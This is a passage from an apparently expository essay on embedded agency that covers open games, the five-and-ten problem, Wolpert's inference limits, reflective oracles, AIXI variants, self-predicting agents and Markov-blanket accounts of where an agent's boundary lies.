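In this case, only "always r" remains. In the other columns, Bruno would prefer a different reply to Ada's best move. Ada's R and Bruno's "always r" are best responses to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium.

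When two players move in sequence, the composite tests Bruno's reply only at the move Ada actually makes. The product of selection functions meets a stronger requirement. Suppose we raise Bruno's payoff at Ll from 1 to 3. R and "always r" are still a Nash equilibrium, because Ada would get 0 from L and Bruno never has to carry out his reply to it. But if Ada did pick L, Bruno would now prefer l. The product accounts for this and returns (L, l), which is better for both players.

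Players in an open game don't have to maximise anything. Ghani and colleagues describe two people who each care only about whether their move matches the other's. If both want to match, there is an equilibrium for each move. If one wants to match and the other wants to differ, there is no equilibrium without randomising. The householder who lights the lamp only for a visitor and the visitor who comes only when it is dark are an example of this second case.

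### One player with several decisions

The original open games include only decisions, not players, so they don't record whether the same person makes two of them. *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2021) shows why this matters with an example in which three players each make one decision and "everyone chooses L" is a Nash equilibrium. If one player makes two of the decisions instead, that player can do better by changing both together, so the equilibrium disappears. In the three-player version, two of the players always receive the same reward, but neither can gain by changing alone. The person who chose left or right twice and forgot the first choice was stuck at "left both times" for the same reason.

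Capucci and colleagues therefore build a game in stages. First they construct its arena, which fixes what each decision-maker can see, which moves lead where and how rewards flow back. Then they group the decisions by player. Last, they give each player a selection function, which represents that player's preferences. This step comes last because preferences don't combine the way arenas do. We can't work out how someone who makes two decisions would choose between pairs of moves just from a rule for each decision.

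Grouping changes who the agents are without changing what can happen in the arena, as when Xavier and Yvonne became a team. Two ways to combine arenas also resemble operations on frames. If the environment picks which of several arenas to play, the players need a strategy for each, as in a product of frames. If the players pick, they need a strategy only for the arena they choose, as in a sum.

Capucci and colleagues represent an information set by copying one choice to every node in the set. For the absent-minded driver, this would leave only his two real policies. They prove that translating any finite game tree in this way preserves its Nash equilibria.

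### Where the valuation comes from

All these constructions require the outcome of every move, including the moves nobody makes. Ada rejects L because it would give her 0, even though she never plays L. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) describes an open game as a component that chooses partly by counterfactual reasoning about how its environment might react. In diagrams of such games, the wires representing this reasoning run from the future back to the present. The modeller draws these wires and writes down the outcome function, but Emmy, the agent inside her own world, has no one to do this for her.

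The outcome may not be a function of the moves. Suppose Bruno has read the program that Ada runs, and his reply depends on both her move and how she chose it. Then $b(L)$ has no fixed value. One could treat programs, rather than L and R, as Ada's options, but this requires an outcome for every program she might have run, even though she runs only one.

Defenders of the approach have a good answer to part of this objection. Ada doesn't need a complete table of outcomes. Escardó and Oliva use the product to search for values that make a logical formula true, and the search looks only at the variables the formula needs. For example, there are eight ways to assign true and false to the variables in "$x_0$, or both $x_1$ and $x_2$", but setting $x_0$ to true is enough to make the formula true, so the search can ignore the other two. An agent much smaller than its world may therefore still be able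 to use the method, provided it can get an answer to each question it asks.

The answers can also be guesses, since a selection function works on any valuation, even an inaccurate one. Suppose Ada thinks Bruno picks the worse reply with probability $e$, whichever move she makes. L is then worth $3e$ to her and R is worth $e + 2(1-e) = 2 - e$, so she should switch to L if she expects him to pick the worse reply more than half the time.

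*The Selection Monad Transformer* (Oliva, 2021) uses noughts and crosses to show where this matters. Perfect players always draw, so every first move is optimal, but some first moves are surely better against an opponent who makes mistakes. *Selection Monad and Higher-Order Games* (Oliva, 2023) lists irrational or suboptimal players as a topic of current work. The rules in *Higher-Order Game Theory* (2025) can return something more complex than a single option, so the result could be a probability distribution.

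When Ada has guesses instead of known outcomes, the theorem guarantees only that her choice is optimal if her guesses are right. Relying on that condition is reasonable when the guesses are about Bruno, because Ada can learn from how he and people like him have replied before. It works less well when the guesses are about Ada herself. If she can work out in advance that she will pick R, then "I pick L" contradicts what she knows, and ordinary logic lets her derive any payoff from it, which is the source of the five-and-ten problem.

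## An agent that predicts a world containing itself

A frame has a column for each way Bruno might reply, but Ada can't use it to find out which column is actual. If Bruno chooses his reply by predicting Ada, the actual column depends on how she reasons, so she has to predict someone who is predicting her. She is also part of the world, so a full prediction of it would include her own choice. Dividing the world into options and environment states solves neither problem, because Ada still has to predict the world using a part of it.

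### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and keeps whichever it takes. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own program and the rules of the situation. It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take five, I get x, and if I take ten, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes five. Otherwise it takes ten.

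Surprisingly, this agent takes five. Let $A$ be its action and $U$ its payoff, and consider the sentence

$$S:\quad (A = 5 \to U = 5)\ \wedge\ (A = 10 \to U = 0)$$

- Suppose $S$ has a proof that is short enough for the agent to find. Then the agent takes five.
- If it takes five, it gets 5, so the first half of $S$ is true. It does not take ten, so the second half is true too, because logic counts "if P, then Q" as true whenever P is false.
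- So if $S$ is provable, $S$ is true, and the agent's own proof system can go through this argument.

The logician Martin Löb proved that any proof system of the usual strength that proves "if $S$ is provable, then $S$" also proves $S$. So $S$ has a proof, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the five.

Everything the agent has proved is true. Its mistake is to treat "if I take ten, I get 0" as a prediction of what would happen if it took ten, when the sentence is true only because the agent doesn't take ten.

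One patch, the chicken rule, makes the agent take any action as soon as it proves that it won't take that action. This keeps the agent from knowing its own action until it acts. The argument for $S$ then fails at the first step. To conclude that it takes five, the agent would have to prove that the chicken rule never fires, which would require proving its own proof system consistent. Gödel showed that such systems cannot do this.

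### A fact that every predictor misses

The physicist David Wolpert (2008), in *Physical Limits of Inference*, derives a limit on prediction that does not come from limits on proof or computing power. He starts from a set $W$ of possible worlds and defines an inference device as a pair of functions on $W$. The setup function $X$ gives how the device is set up in each world, such as the question typed into it. The conclusion function $Y$ gives its answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no, and each answer occurs in some world.

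Let $F$ be a yes-or-no fact about the world, also written as a function with the values 1 and −1. The device infers $F$ if it has one setup that makes it answer "Is $F$ true?" correctly in every world and another that does the same for "Is $F$ false?":

$$\exists x\ \forall w:\ X(w) = x \Rightarrow Y(w) = F(w)$$

$$\exists x'\ \forall w:\ X(w) = x' \Rightarrow Y(w) = -F(w)$$

The definition doesn't mention time, so it covers memory and observation as well as prediction.

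No device can infer every fact, because none can infer its own answer. To do so, the device would need a setup $x'$ such that $Y(w) = -Y(w)$ in every world $w$ with that setup, but only 0 equals its own negative. This means that no setup can make the device correctly answer the question "Will your answer be no?"

This fact may seem too contrived to matter, but the same step gives a result about two devices, $(X_1, Y_1)$ and $(X_2, Y_2)$. Call them independent if every setup of one occurs together with every setup of the other in at least one world. The logic of action places the same condition on agents who choose at the same moment. Two independent devices cannot each infer the other's answer. To prove this, suppose they could. The first device then has a setup $x_1$ that guarantees $Y_1 = Y_2$, and the second has a setup $x_2$ that guarantees $Y_2 = -Y_1$. By independence, some world $w$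 has both setups, so

$$Y_1(w) = Y_2(w) = -Y_1(w)$$

which is impossible.

Inference in one direction is still possible. For example, the second device's answer could be a free bit that the first device copies under one setup and reverses under another. The first device then infers the second, but the second can't infer the first, because the first device's answer depends on a setup that the second does nothing to determine.

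Wolpert's argument assumes nothing about the laws of physics. He uses it against Laplace's claim that an intellect with full knowledge of the present could calculate the whole future. If two such intellects existed and anyone could put any question to either, at least one of them would sometimes be wrong about the other. The theorem rules out only answers that are right in every world, so it still allows a device that is right in most worlds or one that gives probabilities.

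### AIXI in a world with another AIXI

AIXI, the ideal agent that weighs every program that could be its environment, does use probabilities, but another obstacle stops it from predicting a world that contains a second AIXI. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, define AIXI in a form that makes the obstacle easy to find. Let $h$ be the history so far, $a$ the next action and $e$ the next percept. AIXI predicts with a weighted average of environments $\nu$:

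$$\xi(e \mid h, a) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\, \nu(e \mid h, a), \qquad w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

Here $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$. The weights shift towards environments that predicted AIXI's percepts well, and AIXI maximises expected reward under $\xi$.

The sum includes every environment whose probabilities are lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can print lower bounds that never fall and that approach the true probability. The mixture $\xi$ has this property too, but AIXI's choices do not. The obvious method is to compute how much each action is worth and give probability 1 to the one that looks best so far. Suppose the program has shown that left is worth at least 0.4 and right at least 0.3, so it prints 1 as the lower bound on the probability of left. If it later finds that right is worth at least 0.5, it has to reduce a bound that must never fall.

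The computer scientist Jan Leike proved that no other method succeeds either. Meulemans and colleagues note that even limit-computability, which is often attributed to AIXI, holds only for a version whose actions need only be nearly optimal. An environment that contains an AIXI is therefore not in the sum.

AIXI loses its main guarantee in such an environment. If the true environment has positive weight, which game theorists call a grain of truth, the predictions of $\xi$ converge to the true probabilities. The total error is also limited. For example, if the true environment has a 20-bit program, AIXI's expected prediction error, measured by relative entropy, adds up to at most 20 bits over its whole life. Without a grain of truth, AIXI may still predict well, but no theorem guarantees it.

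Adding the missing environments to the list doesn't help by itself. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies that the other might follow, and each finds its own best policy given its list. If the first agent's best policy isn't on the second agent's list, we can add it, but this changes the second agent's beliefs and may change its best policy. The first agent's list may lack that new policy, and adding it changes the first agent's beliefs in turn. We need a list that already contains the best policies of agents who use it. Such a list would be valuable because, as Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993, Bayesian players in a repeated game come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth.

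### An oracle that may toss a coin

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult about questions no program can settle. The usual oracles answer questions only about programs that cannot consult them. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced an oracle that answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a program $M$ with input $h$ outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$. The oracle answers yes if the true probability is higher than $p$ and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

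This exception prevents contradictions. Suppose a program receives a yes-or-no answer to whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either answer would be false if it were given every time. If a fair coin toss decides the answer, there is no contradiction, because the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2.

The same thing happens between two players in matching pennies. Ada and Bruno each show heads or tails. Ada wins if the coins match, and Bruno wins if they differ. Ada's program asks the oracle whether Bruno shows heads with probability greater than 1/2, and she shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. Bruno's program asks the same question about Ada, but he shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Let $a$ be the probability that Ada shows heads.

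- If $a > 1/2$, the oracle tells Bruno yes, so he always shows tails. It therefore tells Ada no, so she always shows tails, and $a = 0$.
- If $a < 1/2$, the oracle tells Bruno no, so he always shows heads. It therefore tells Ada yes, so she always shows heads, and $a = 1$.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so $a = 1/2$. Ada acts on the oracle's answer about Bruno, so that answer must be random, and it can be random only if Bruno also shows heads with probability exactly 1/2. Each player's strategy is then a best response to the other's, so they play the game's only Nash equilibrium.

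The probabilities need not be 1/2. Suppose Ada gets 3 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails. Heads is better for her if Bruno shows heads more than a quarter of the time, so she asks the oracle whether his probability of heads is above 1/4 instead of 1/2. By the same reasoning, Ada shows heads with probability 1/2 and Bruno with probability 1/4, and the oracle has to answer yes to Bruno three times out of four.

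Fallenstein and her co-authors proved that a reflective oracle exists and that agents who use it to choose their best actions play a Nash equilibrium. Each agent treats the other players as an ordinary part of the environment program. The result is compatible with Wolpert's theorem because each player knows the other's probabilities but can't predict how the other's coin will land.

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used the oracle to build the list of hypotheses that the two agents needed, which consists of all the programs that can consult the oracle. An agent can find the probability that any of these programs assigns to the next percept by asking the oracle questions that each halve the range of possible values, so ten questions narrow the range to about a thousandth. An agent that averages over all these programs and picks the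 best action is then itself a program that consults the oracle, so it is on the list. This agent is called reflective AIXI. They also showed that one such oracle is limit-computable.

A grain of truth makes the agent's predictions accurate, but the agent may still act badly because it may never learn what its untried actions would do. Leike and his co-authors proved that agents using Thompson sampling reach approximate Nash equilibria in unknown environments. Every so often, such an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one.

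Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach to embeddedness. They think its main limitation is that it still has unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

### Joint AIXI

Reflective AIXI can have copies of itself in its environment, but it still treats its own actions as inputs from outside. The most direct way to change this is to use one mixture to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. People had usually assumed it would fail, but nobody seemed to have analysed it in detail.

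Joint AIXI's hypotheses are programs that print an entire history, including the agent's actions. To forecast the effect of an action, the agent adds that action to the history and uses its weighted mixture of hypotheses to predict the next percept. A hypothesis therefore gains weight when it correctly predicts the agent's own action. In ordinary AIXI, an action by itself never changes the weight of any hypothesis.

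The negative result concerns perhaps the simplest possible environment, in which the agent picks 0 or 1 at each step and receives that number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI's mixture learns this rule whatever the agent does. But for some sequence of actions, the joint mixture assigns the correct rewards a total probability that falls to zero. Any such sequence must be uncomputable. The mixture's failure to find a pattern in the actions spoils its predictions of the rewards, even though each reward just repeats the action before it.

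The positive result requires rescaling the probabilities in the universal mixture at every step so that they add up to 1. Without rescaling, they add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing. The rescaled mixture learns any deterministic environment, meaning that the probability it gives to the correct next percept approaches 1 for every sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter think this is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

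Both results cover the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce the harmful sequence. The negative theorem therefore shows that the usual guarantee is missing, but it doesn't settle whether joint AIXI would behave badly in any reasonable environment.

Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as adversarial because joint AIXI, like AIXI, is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. None of these hypotheses describes what joint AIXI will do, so it has no grain of truth about itself. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had gone further, with a model in which the agent is only some bits on the tape of the machine that runs the environment. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

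### A mixture of universes

Meulemans and colleagues combine the two ideas. Their embedded agent predicts its own actions along with its percepts, as joint AIXI does, and it uses an oracle to make sure that its hypotheses include worlds with agents like itself. They call each hypothesis a universe, since it generates both sides of the interaction. If $\rho$ is the mixture of universes $\lambda$, then the agent's forecast after taking action $a$ is

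$$\rho(e \mid h, a) = \sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda \mid h, a)\, \lambda(e \mid h, a)$$

Unlike in AIXI's formula, the weights here depend on $a$, the action the agent is considering. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under these forecasts.

The oracle can be a reflective oracle or a new kind, the reflective universal inductor. The new oracle directly answers questions about the mixture $\rho$, such as whether it gives the next bit a probability greater than $p$. But $\rho$ averages over programs that consult this oracle, so the oracle's definition is circular. The main technical result is that an oracle satisfying this definition exists for every suitable prior.

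A reflective oracle has to divide the probability that a program runs forever between the program's possible outputs, and the division can be arbitrary. If a program outputs 1 with a probability of 30%, outputs 0 with a probability of 50%, and otherwise runs forever, the oracle has to assign the remaining 20%, so it may act as if the probability of a 1 were anything from 30% to 50%. These arbitrary assignments affect the mixture in ways unrelated to how simple each program is. The new oracle avoids this, but it limits the programs. Before printing each bit, a program must fix the number of questions it will ask for that bit without consulting the oracle. An agent that plans perfectly over an endless future might need infinitely many questions, so the theorems for the new oracle cover agents that plan further ahead and more precisely over time.

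Meulemans and colleagues prove that both kinds of agent have, among their hypotheses, a universe that contains the agents themselves. The agents' forecasts of themselves and each other therefore converge to the truth. Predicting each other's predictions doesn't lead to an endless calculation, because the oracle supplies forecasts that are already consistent with one another.

Another theorem shows that an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and relies on its forecast of its own behaviour for the rest, may never learn to act optimally according to its own beliefs, even if those beliefs contain a grain of truth. The theorem also disproves a conjecture about Self-AIXI, an earlier self-predicting agent that plans one step ahead and keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment.

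### Playing against a possible copy

Because the weights depend on the agent's own action, the agent can treat a choice as evidence about anyone who resembles it. Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting pays 1 more. Now suppose the agent gives a probability $c$ to the hypothesis that the other player is an exact copy of it. A copy does whatever the agent does. If the other player isn't a copy, let $q$ be the probability that it cooperates. The expected payoffs are

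$$\text{cooperate: } 2c + 2(1-c)\,q \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } 1 + 2(1-c)\,q$$

The agent therefore cooperates if $c$ is greater than 1/2, whatever the value of $q$.

If two copies play repeatedly without knowing that they are copies, they can find out from their moves. Let $\alpha$ be the initial probability of facing a copy. Otherwise, the other player's policy is an independent draw from the same prior as the agent's own. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a policy drawn from this prior would defect in the first $k$ rounds against a player who also defects. Two copies need only one such draw and two unrelated players need two, so after $k$ rounds of mutual defection

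$$c = \frac{\alpha\, m_k}{\alpha\, m_k + (1-\alpha)\, m_k^2} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\, m_k}$$

For example, with $\alpha$ = 20% and made-up values for $m_k$, the agents defect three times and then start to cooperate:

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | $m_k$ | Probability of facing a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 45% | Defect |
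| 3 | 0.2 | 56% | Cooperate |

From then on, every matching move makes the copy hypothesis more likely, so they keep cooperating. If the other player always defects, the agent loses 1 in the fourth round. The mismatch rules out the copy hypothesis, and the agent defects in every later round.

The result depends heavily on the prior. With $\alpha$ = 5% and a prior that assigns 10% probability to policies that go on defecting forever, $m_k$ never falls below 0.1, and the probability of facing a copy never rises above about 34%. Two identical agents would then defect forever.

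Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for short programs favours a high $\alpha$, since a program for a universe with two copies of the agent needs to describe it only once. They prove a more general version. Suppose the shortest programs for an agent and its environment are each 1,000 bits long and share 900 bits of code. A program for both needs about 1,100 bits instead of 2,000, so the prior gives the pair roughly $2^{900}$ times the weight it would have if the two were independent. For every choice of universal computer, some pairs of agent and environment have arbitrarily strong links of this kind.

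On average over universes drawn from its own prior, an agent that accounts for links between itself and its environment predicts at least as well as one that ignores them. It may learn more slowly in universes without similar agents. If its prior contains no such links, it behaves exactly like a dualistic agent.

Meulemans and colleagues describe the long-run behaviour of these agents with a new kind of equilibrium, the subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy must be the best one given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how the others' actions are linked to its own, and these beliefs must match everything that actually happens. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once can be such an equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium. The agents converge to approximate equilibria of this kind, or to a variant of them when each agent sees only part of what happens.

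The causal objection is that cooperating for this reason is irrational, because the other player's move doesn't depend physically on the agent's, so defecting gains 1 whatever the other player does. Meulemans and colleagues reply that this reasoning suits an agent that intervenes in a world from outside. An agent inside the world deliberates through a process that is part of that world, they argue, and it predicts less well if it ignores what its deliberation reveals about similar processes. The reply seems convincing about prediction but less clearly so about choice, because the agent's forecasts of what would follow from actions it doesn't take may never be tested.

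The five-and-ten problem returns in this form. Suppose an agent considers three universes:

| Universe | Agent takes | Agent gets | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5 | 5 | 99% |
| Second | $10, which is forged | 0 | 0.9% |
| Third | $10 | 10 | 0.1% |

Given that it takes ten, the agent thinks it is nine times as likely to be in the second universe as in the third, so it expects to get 1. It therefore takes five and gets 5, as happens in the first universe. Its prior has a grain of truth, since the first universe is the real one, and its forecasts of what will happen are perfect. Only its belief about what it would get by taking ten is wrong, and nothing it experiences will correct that belief.

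The agent must give every action a nonzero probability, because a forecast conditional on an action with probability zero is undefined. This prevents it from deriving an arbitrary payoff for taking ten, as the proof-searching agent could, but it doesn't make the forecast accurate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy, however bad, there are beliefs under which an embedded agent will follow it. They call such beliefs dogmatic and note that embeddedness can make them worse, because the agent can take deviating from its policy as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Exploring at random, for instance with Thompson sampling, can free the agent from such beliefs, but it can also lead the agent to do something that permanently disables it.

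### Uncertainty about arithmetic

An embedded agent of this kind is unsure which program runs the world, but it can use its oracle to find out what any program that finishes would output. Real agents cannot do this. A person may know every line of a program without knowing its output, or know a number without knowing whether it is prime. This is called logical uncertainty, because the answer follows by logic from what the person already knows.

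Garrabrant's *Time in Cartesian Frames* describes connecting his theory with logical uncertainty as a major open problem. The difficulty is that a frame assumes fully specified worlds. Suppose someone has to bet on whether 8,051 is prime. It isn't, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. If the frame has a column in which the number is prime, we have to specify a world in which this multiplication has a different result, and it is unclear what else would be true there. If we leave the column out, betting that the number isn't prime is certain to win, and the frame no longer represents the doubt that makes the bet a real decision. The computer that tests for primes didn't raise this problem, because it could receive different numbers in different worlds.

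Logical uncertainty causes the most trouble when the unknown calculation is about the agent. In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, the agent may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

The agent has much more computing power than the predictor, so it can simulate the predictor and learn what is in the closed box before choosing. Whatever it learns, taking both boxes then gains it an extra $1,000. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can reason that any agent that works out the prediction first and then picks the better option will take both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty. The powerful agent therefore gets $1,000, while a simpler agent that always takes only the closed box gets $1,000,000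 because the predictor can foresee its choice.

The agent seems to observe the prediction and also to control it by how it chooses. In a frame with at least one environment state, no property can be both observable and controllable. If the predictor is always right, an agent that commits to taking only the closed box ensures that the box is full, and an agent that commits to taking both boxes ensures that the closed one is empty. The policy of taking both boxes if the closed one is full, and only the closed one if it is empty, then fits no possible world. The frame therefore has no row for that policy, and the prediction is not observable, even though the agent can calculate it.

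Garrabrant considers a version in which the agent receives a proof of what it will do. The agent's decision about how to respond to such a proof helps determine whether it receives one. The proof must also compress the agent's deliberation, because the agent could not otherwise process it. He suggests that some details of the proof are therefore not true inputs, and that the decision about how to respond comes before the proof in "logical time", an order that can differ from chronological order. He has not yet defined this order, but he hopes frames are a step towards treating the distinction between an agent's inputs and outputs as a matter of degree.

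## A cell and its surroundings: finding the boundary when no choices are given

In the cases so far, someone had already decided that Ada, the driver or AIXI was an agent with options. Rohin Shah, who summarised Garrabrant's theory for the *Alignment Newsletter*, points out that a frame takes choice as fundamental, so we can't apply it directly to deterministic physical laws. If each state of the world has only one possible successor, only one row of the matrix ever happens, and the laws don't specify the others.

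The mathematics of frames doesn't rule out a bad candidate either. In Shah's example, the agent is the atmosphere, which "chooses" whether to trap sunlight. The environment contains ice sheets, which either melt or stay frozen. The world is hot if the atmosphere traps sunlight and the ice melts, neutral if only one of these happens, and cool otherwise. This is a valid frame, and Shah picked it because nobody should model the atmosphere as an agent.

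Suppose we have a complete record of every molecule in a drop of pond water, but nobody has told us that the drop contains a living cell. What in the record could show us where the cell ends, and whether it is an agent?

### The membrane as a Markov blanket

One proposal relies on statistics. The inside of a cell and its surroundings affect each other only by way of the membrane. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes inside and outside independent once we know the state of the set:

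$$p(\text{inside}, \text{outside} \mid \text{blanket}) = p(\text{inside} \mid \text{blanket})\; p(\text{outside} \mid \text{blanket})$$

For example, suppose a nutrient is present half the time, a receptor in the membrane correctly registers whether it is present in 90% of cases, and a gene inside the cell follows the receptor in 80%. The gene then matches the nutrient in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases, so each is evidence about the other. But once we know the state of the receptor, learning about the nutrient doesn't help us predict the gene, because the gene follows the receptor 80% of the time either way.

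The term "Markov blanket" comes from Pearl's work on networks of variables. A variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The last group is included because, once an effect is known, learning about one of its causes can change how likely the others are. If a faulty gene or a toxin could have killed a cell, finding no toxin in the dead cell makes the gene a more likely cause.

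Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, use the cell as their intuitive example of a living system with a blanket. If the blanket breaks down, nothing distinguishes the cell from everything else, and it ceases to exist. They divide the blanket into sensory states, such as those of receptors, and active states, such as those of the filaments that move the membrane. The division depends on which parts directly influence which:

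| Part | What can directly influence its rate of change |
|---|---|
| Outside | outside, sensory, active |
| Sensory | outside, sensory, active |
| Active | sensory, active, inside |
| Inside | sensory, active, inside |

Each part also undergoes random fluctuations. The definition needs some source of uncertainty, because in a deterministic world whose exact state we know, every probability is 0 or 1. Any two variables are then independent given any third, so every set of them is trivially a blanket.

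Kirchhoff and colleagues claim that Markov blankets nest. The blankets of a cell's parts sit inside those of cells, organisms, and larger systems that include elements of the local environment. A blanket therefore need not coincide with a membrane or skin. Having a blanket also doesn't make something an agent, because the definition covers a gas in a container and a pair of coupled pendulums. Kirchhoff and colleagues therefore call a system autonomous only if it can also adjust how it is coupled to its surroundings.

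### Sixteen cells that sort themselves

In *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020) simulated how a group of cells might form a blanket of its own. They started with 16 identical cells that each already had a blanket. Every cell could become an internal, active or sensory member of the group, and it gave off a chemical signal that was specific to its type and faded with distance.

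Each cell also had built-in expectations about the signals that a cell of its type should receive from others:

| Type of cell | Expects internal signals | Expects active signals | Expects sensory signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | yes | yes | no |
| Active | yes | yes | yes |
| Sensory | no | yes | yes |

No cell started with information about its type or place. Each one inferred its type from what it sensed, then moved and gave off signals to reduce the difference between its expected and actual input. The cells settled with an internal cell in the middle, active cells around it and sensory cells on the outside. Different starting positions led to the same arrangement, but small changes to their expectations or to how fast the signals faded altered it.

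A second simulation was meant to cover 16 groups of 16 cells, but Palacios and colleagues simulated only one group in full and assumed that the other 15 behaved like its average. The cells in that group quickly settled into their roles within it. They took longer to converge on the role of the group as a whole, which turned out to be active.

Nobody specified how many cells of each type would form or where they would go, so the layers are a real result. But the table already forbids signals between internal and sensory cells, the separation a blanket requires. The simulation shows that cells with suitable expectations can build a boundary. It doesn't show how to find one in dynamics where nobody has specified such expectations, such as those in our record of the pond water.

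### Influence and information

The simulation rests on the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. According to this principle, anything that has a blanket and persists will behave as if its inside were inferring what lies outside. Let $\psi$ be the outside, $s$ the sensory states, $a$ the active states and $\lambda$ the inside. The free energy is

$$F = -\ln p(s, a, \lambda) + D\big(q(\psi \mid \lambda)\,\big\|\,p(\psi \mid s, a, \lambda)\big)$$

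The first term is large when the cell and its membrane are in an improbable state. In the second term, $q$ is the belief about the outside that the inside supposedly encodes, and $D$ measures how far $q$ is from the correct probabilities. $D$ is never negative and is zero if the belief is exactly right. According to the central lemma, the inside and the active states change in a way that lowers $F$.

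Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that publications on the principle had used two definitions of a blanket. One restricts direct influence, as in the table of influences above. The other requires inside and outside to be independent given the present state of the blanket. They used counterexamples to prove that neither definition implies the other.

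A cell with a memory shows why. Suppose the nutrient rarely appears or disappears, the receptor takes a reading every second that is right 90% of the time, and the inside of the cell stores the previous reading. If the receptor now registers the nutrient, there is a 90% chance that it is present. If the stored reading agrees, the chance is about 99%, and if it disagrees, 50%. The inside therefore carries information about the outside that the present state of the membrane lacks, even though that information came in through the membrane.

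Biehl and colleagues also showed that the lemma, taken at face value, can fail even when both definitions hold. Where the equations hold, the belief may still be wrong, because the equations require only that $D$ doesn't change when the inside and the active states do. A constant error also satisfies this requirement.

Some versions of the theory also assume that there are no circulating flows of a certain kind, in which a system moves between equally probable states, as a planet does on its orbit. The four parts then form a chain, from outside to sensory to active to inside. Sensory states no longer affect the inside directly, and active states no longer affect the outside directly, so Biehl and colleagues question whether the names "sensory" and "active" still fit. The simulated cells have the same layout, with the active layer between the sensory cells and the middle.

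In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) reply to an earlier draft of the critique. They accept some of its observations but deny that any refutes the principle. They say the principle applies only to systems that meet both definitions, which the early papers had not made explicit. They consider the chain a special case because circulating flows between active and internal states can let sensory states affect the inside directly. They also agree that $D$ can be arbitrarily large. Their interpretation requires only that $D$ be roughly constant, though they concede that nothing guarantees this.

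Their reply also narrows the principle. The "beliefs" belong to the average internal state for a given state of the blanket, not to the internal state at any one moment. That avoids some of the objections, but in the cell with a memory, the averaging discards the stored reading, which is the only information the cell has beyond what its receptor registers now.

Aguilera and colleagues continued the dispute with a critique that focused on linear systems. *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022) disagrees with how they treat surprise and free energy, but credits the discussion around their critique with improving general understanding of what the principle covers.

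*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg et al., 2022) raises a more philosophical objection. It distinguishes "Pearl blankets", which are features of a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between a system and its surroundings. The mathematics establishes only Pearl blankets, so getting to Friston blankets requires further assumptions.

Palacios and colleagues describe talk of a cell's beliefs as an "as if" interpretation, comparable to saying that a folding molecule tries to minimise its energy. This reasonably defends the word "belief", but it doesn't help us find the cell's boundary. Friston and colleagues define a thing as something that has a Markov blanket, but every variable in one of Pearl's networks has one, so someone still has to say which blankets matter.

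### A boundary that keeps itself going

Andrew Critch's series of posts *«Boundaries»* (2022) defines an organism as a part of the world whose boundary approximately separates its inside from its environment, and whose decisions help maintain that boundary. The second condition could narrow the choice of boundary, since a cell repairs its own membrane, whereas a gas does nothing to maintain its container.

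Critch also defines the separation over time. Let $V$ be the inside, $A$ and $P$ the active and passive parts of the boundary, and $E$ the environment. The leakage into the organism from one moment to the next is

$$I\big(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1}\,;\; E_t \;\big|\; V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

This measures how much information the environment's present state provides about the organism's next state, beyond what the organism's present state provides. A similar formula measures leakage outwards. The cell with a memory passes this test because its next stored reading is what the receptor registers now. It failed the earlier definition because that definition compares inside and outside at the same moment and ignores what the inside has stored.

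The word "decisions" seems to bring choice back in. We can interpret a decision minimally, as any change that depends only on the organism's own inside and boundary. But then a candle flame seems to qualify too, because it melts the wax and draws in the air that keep it burning. Self-maintenance rules out the gas, but it may not be enough for agency.

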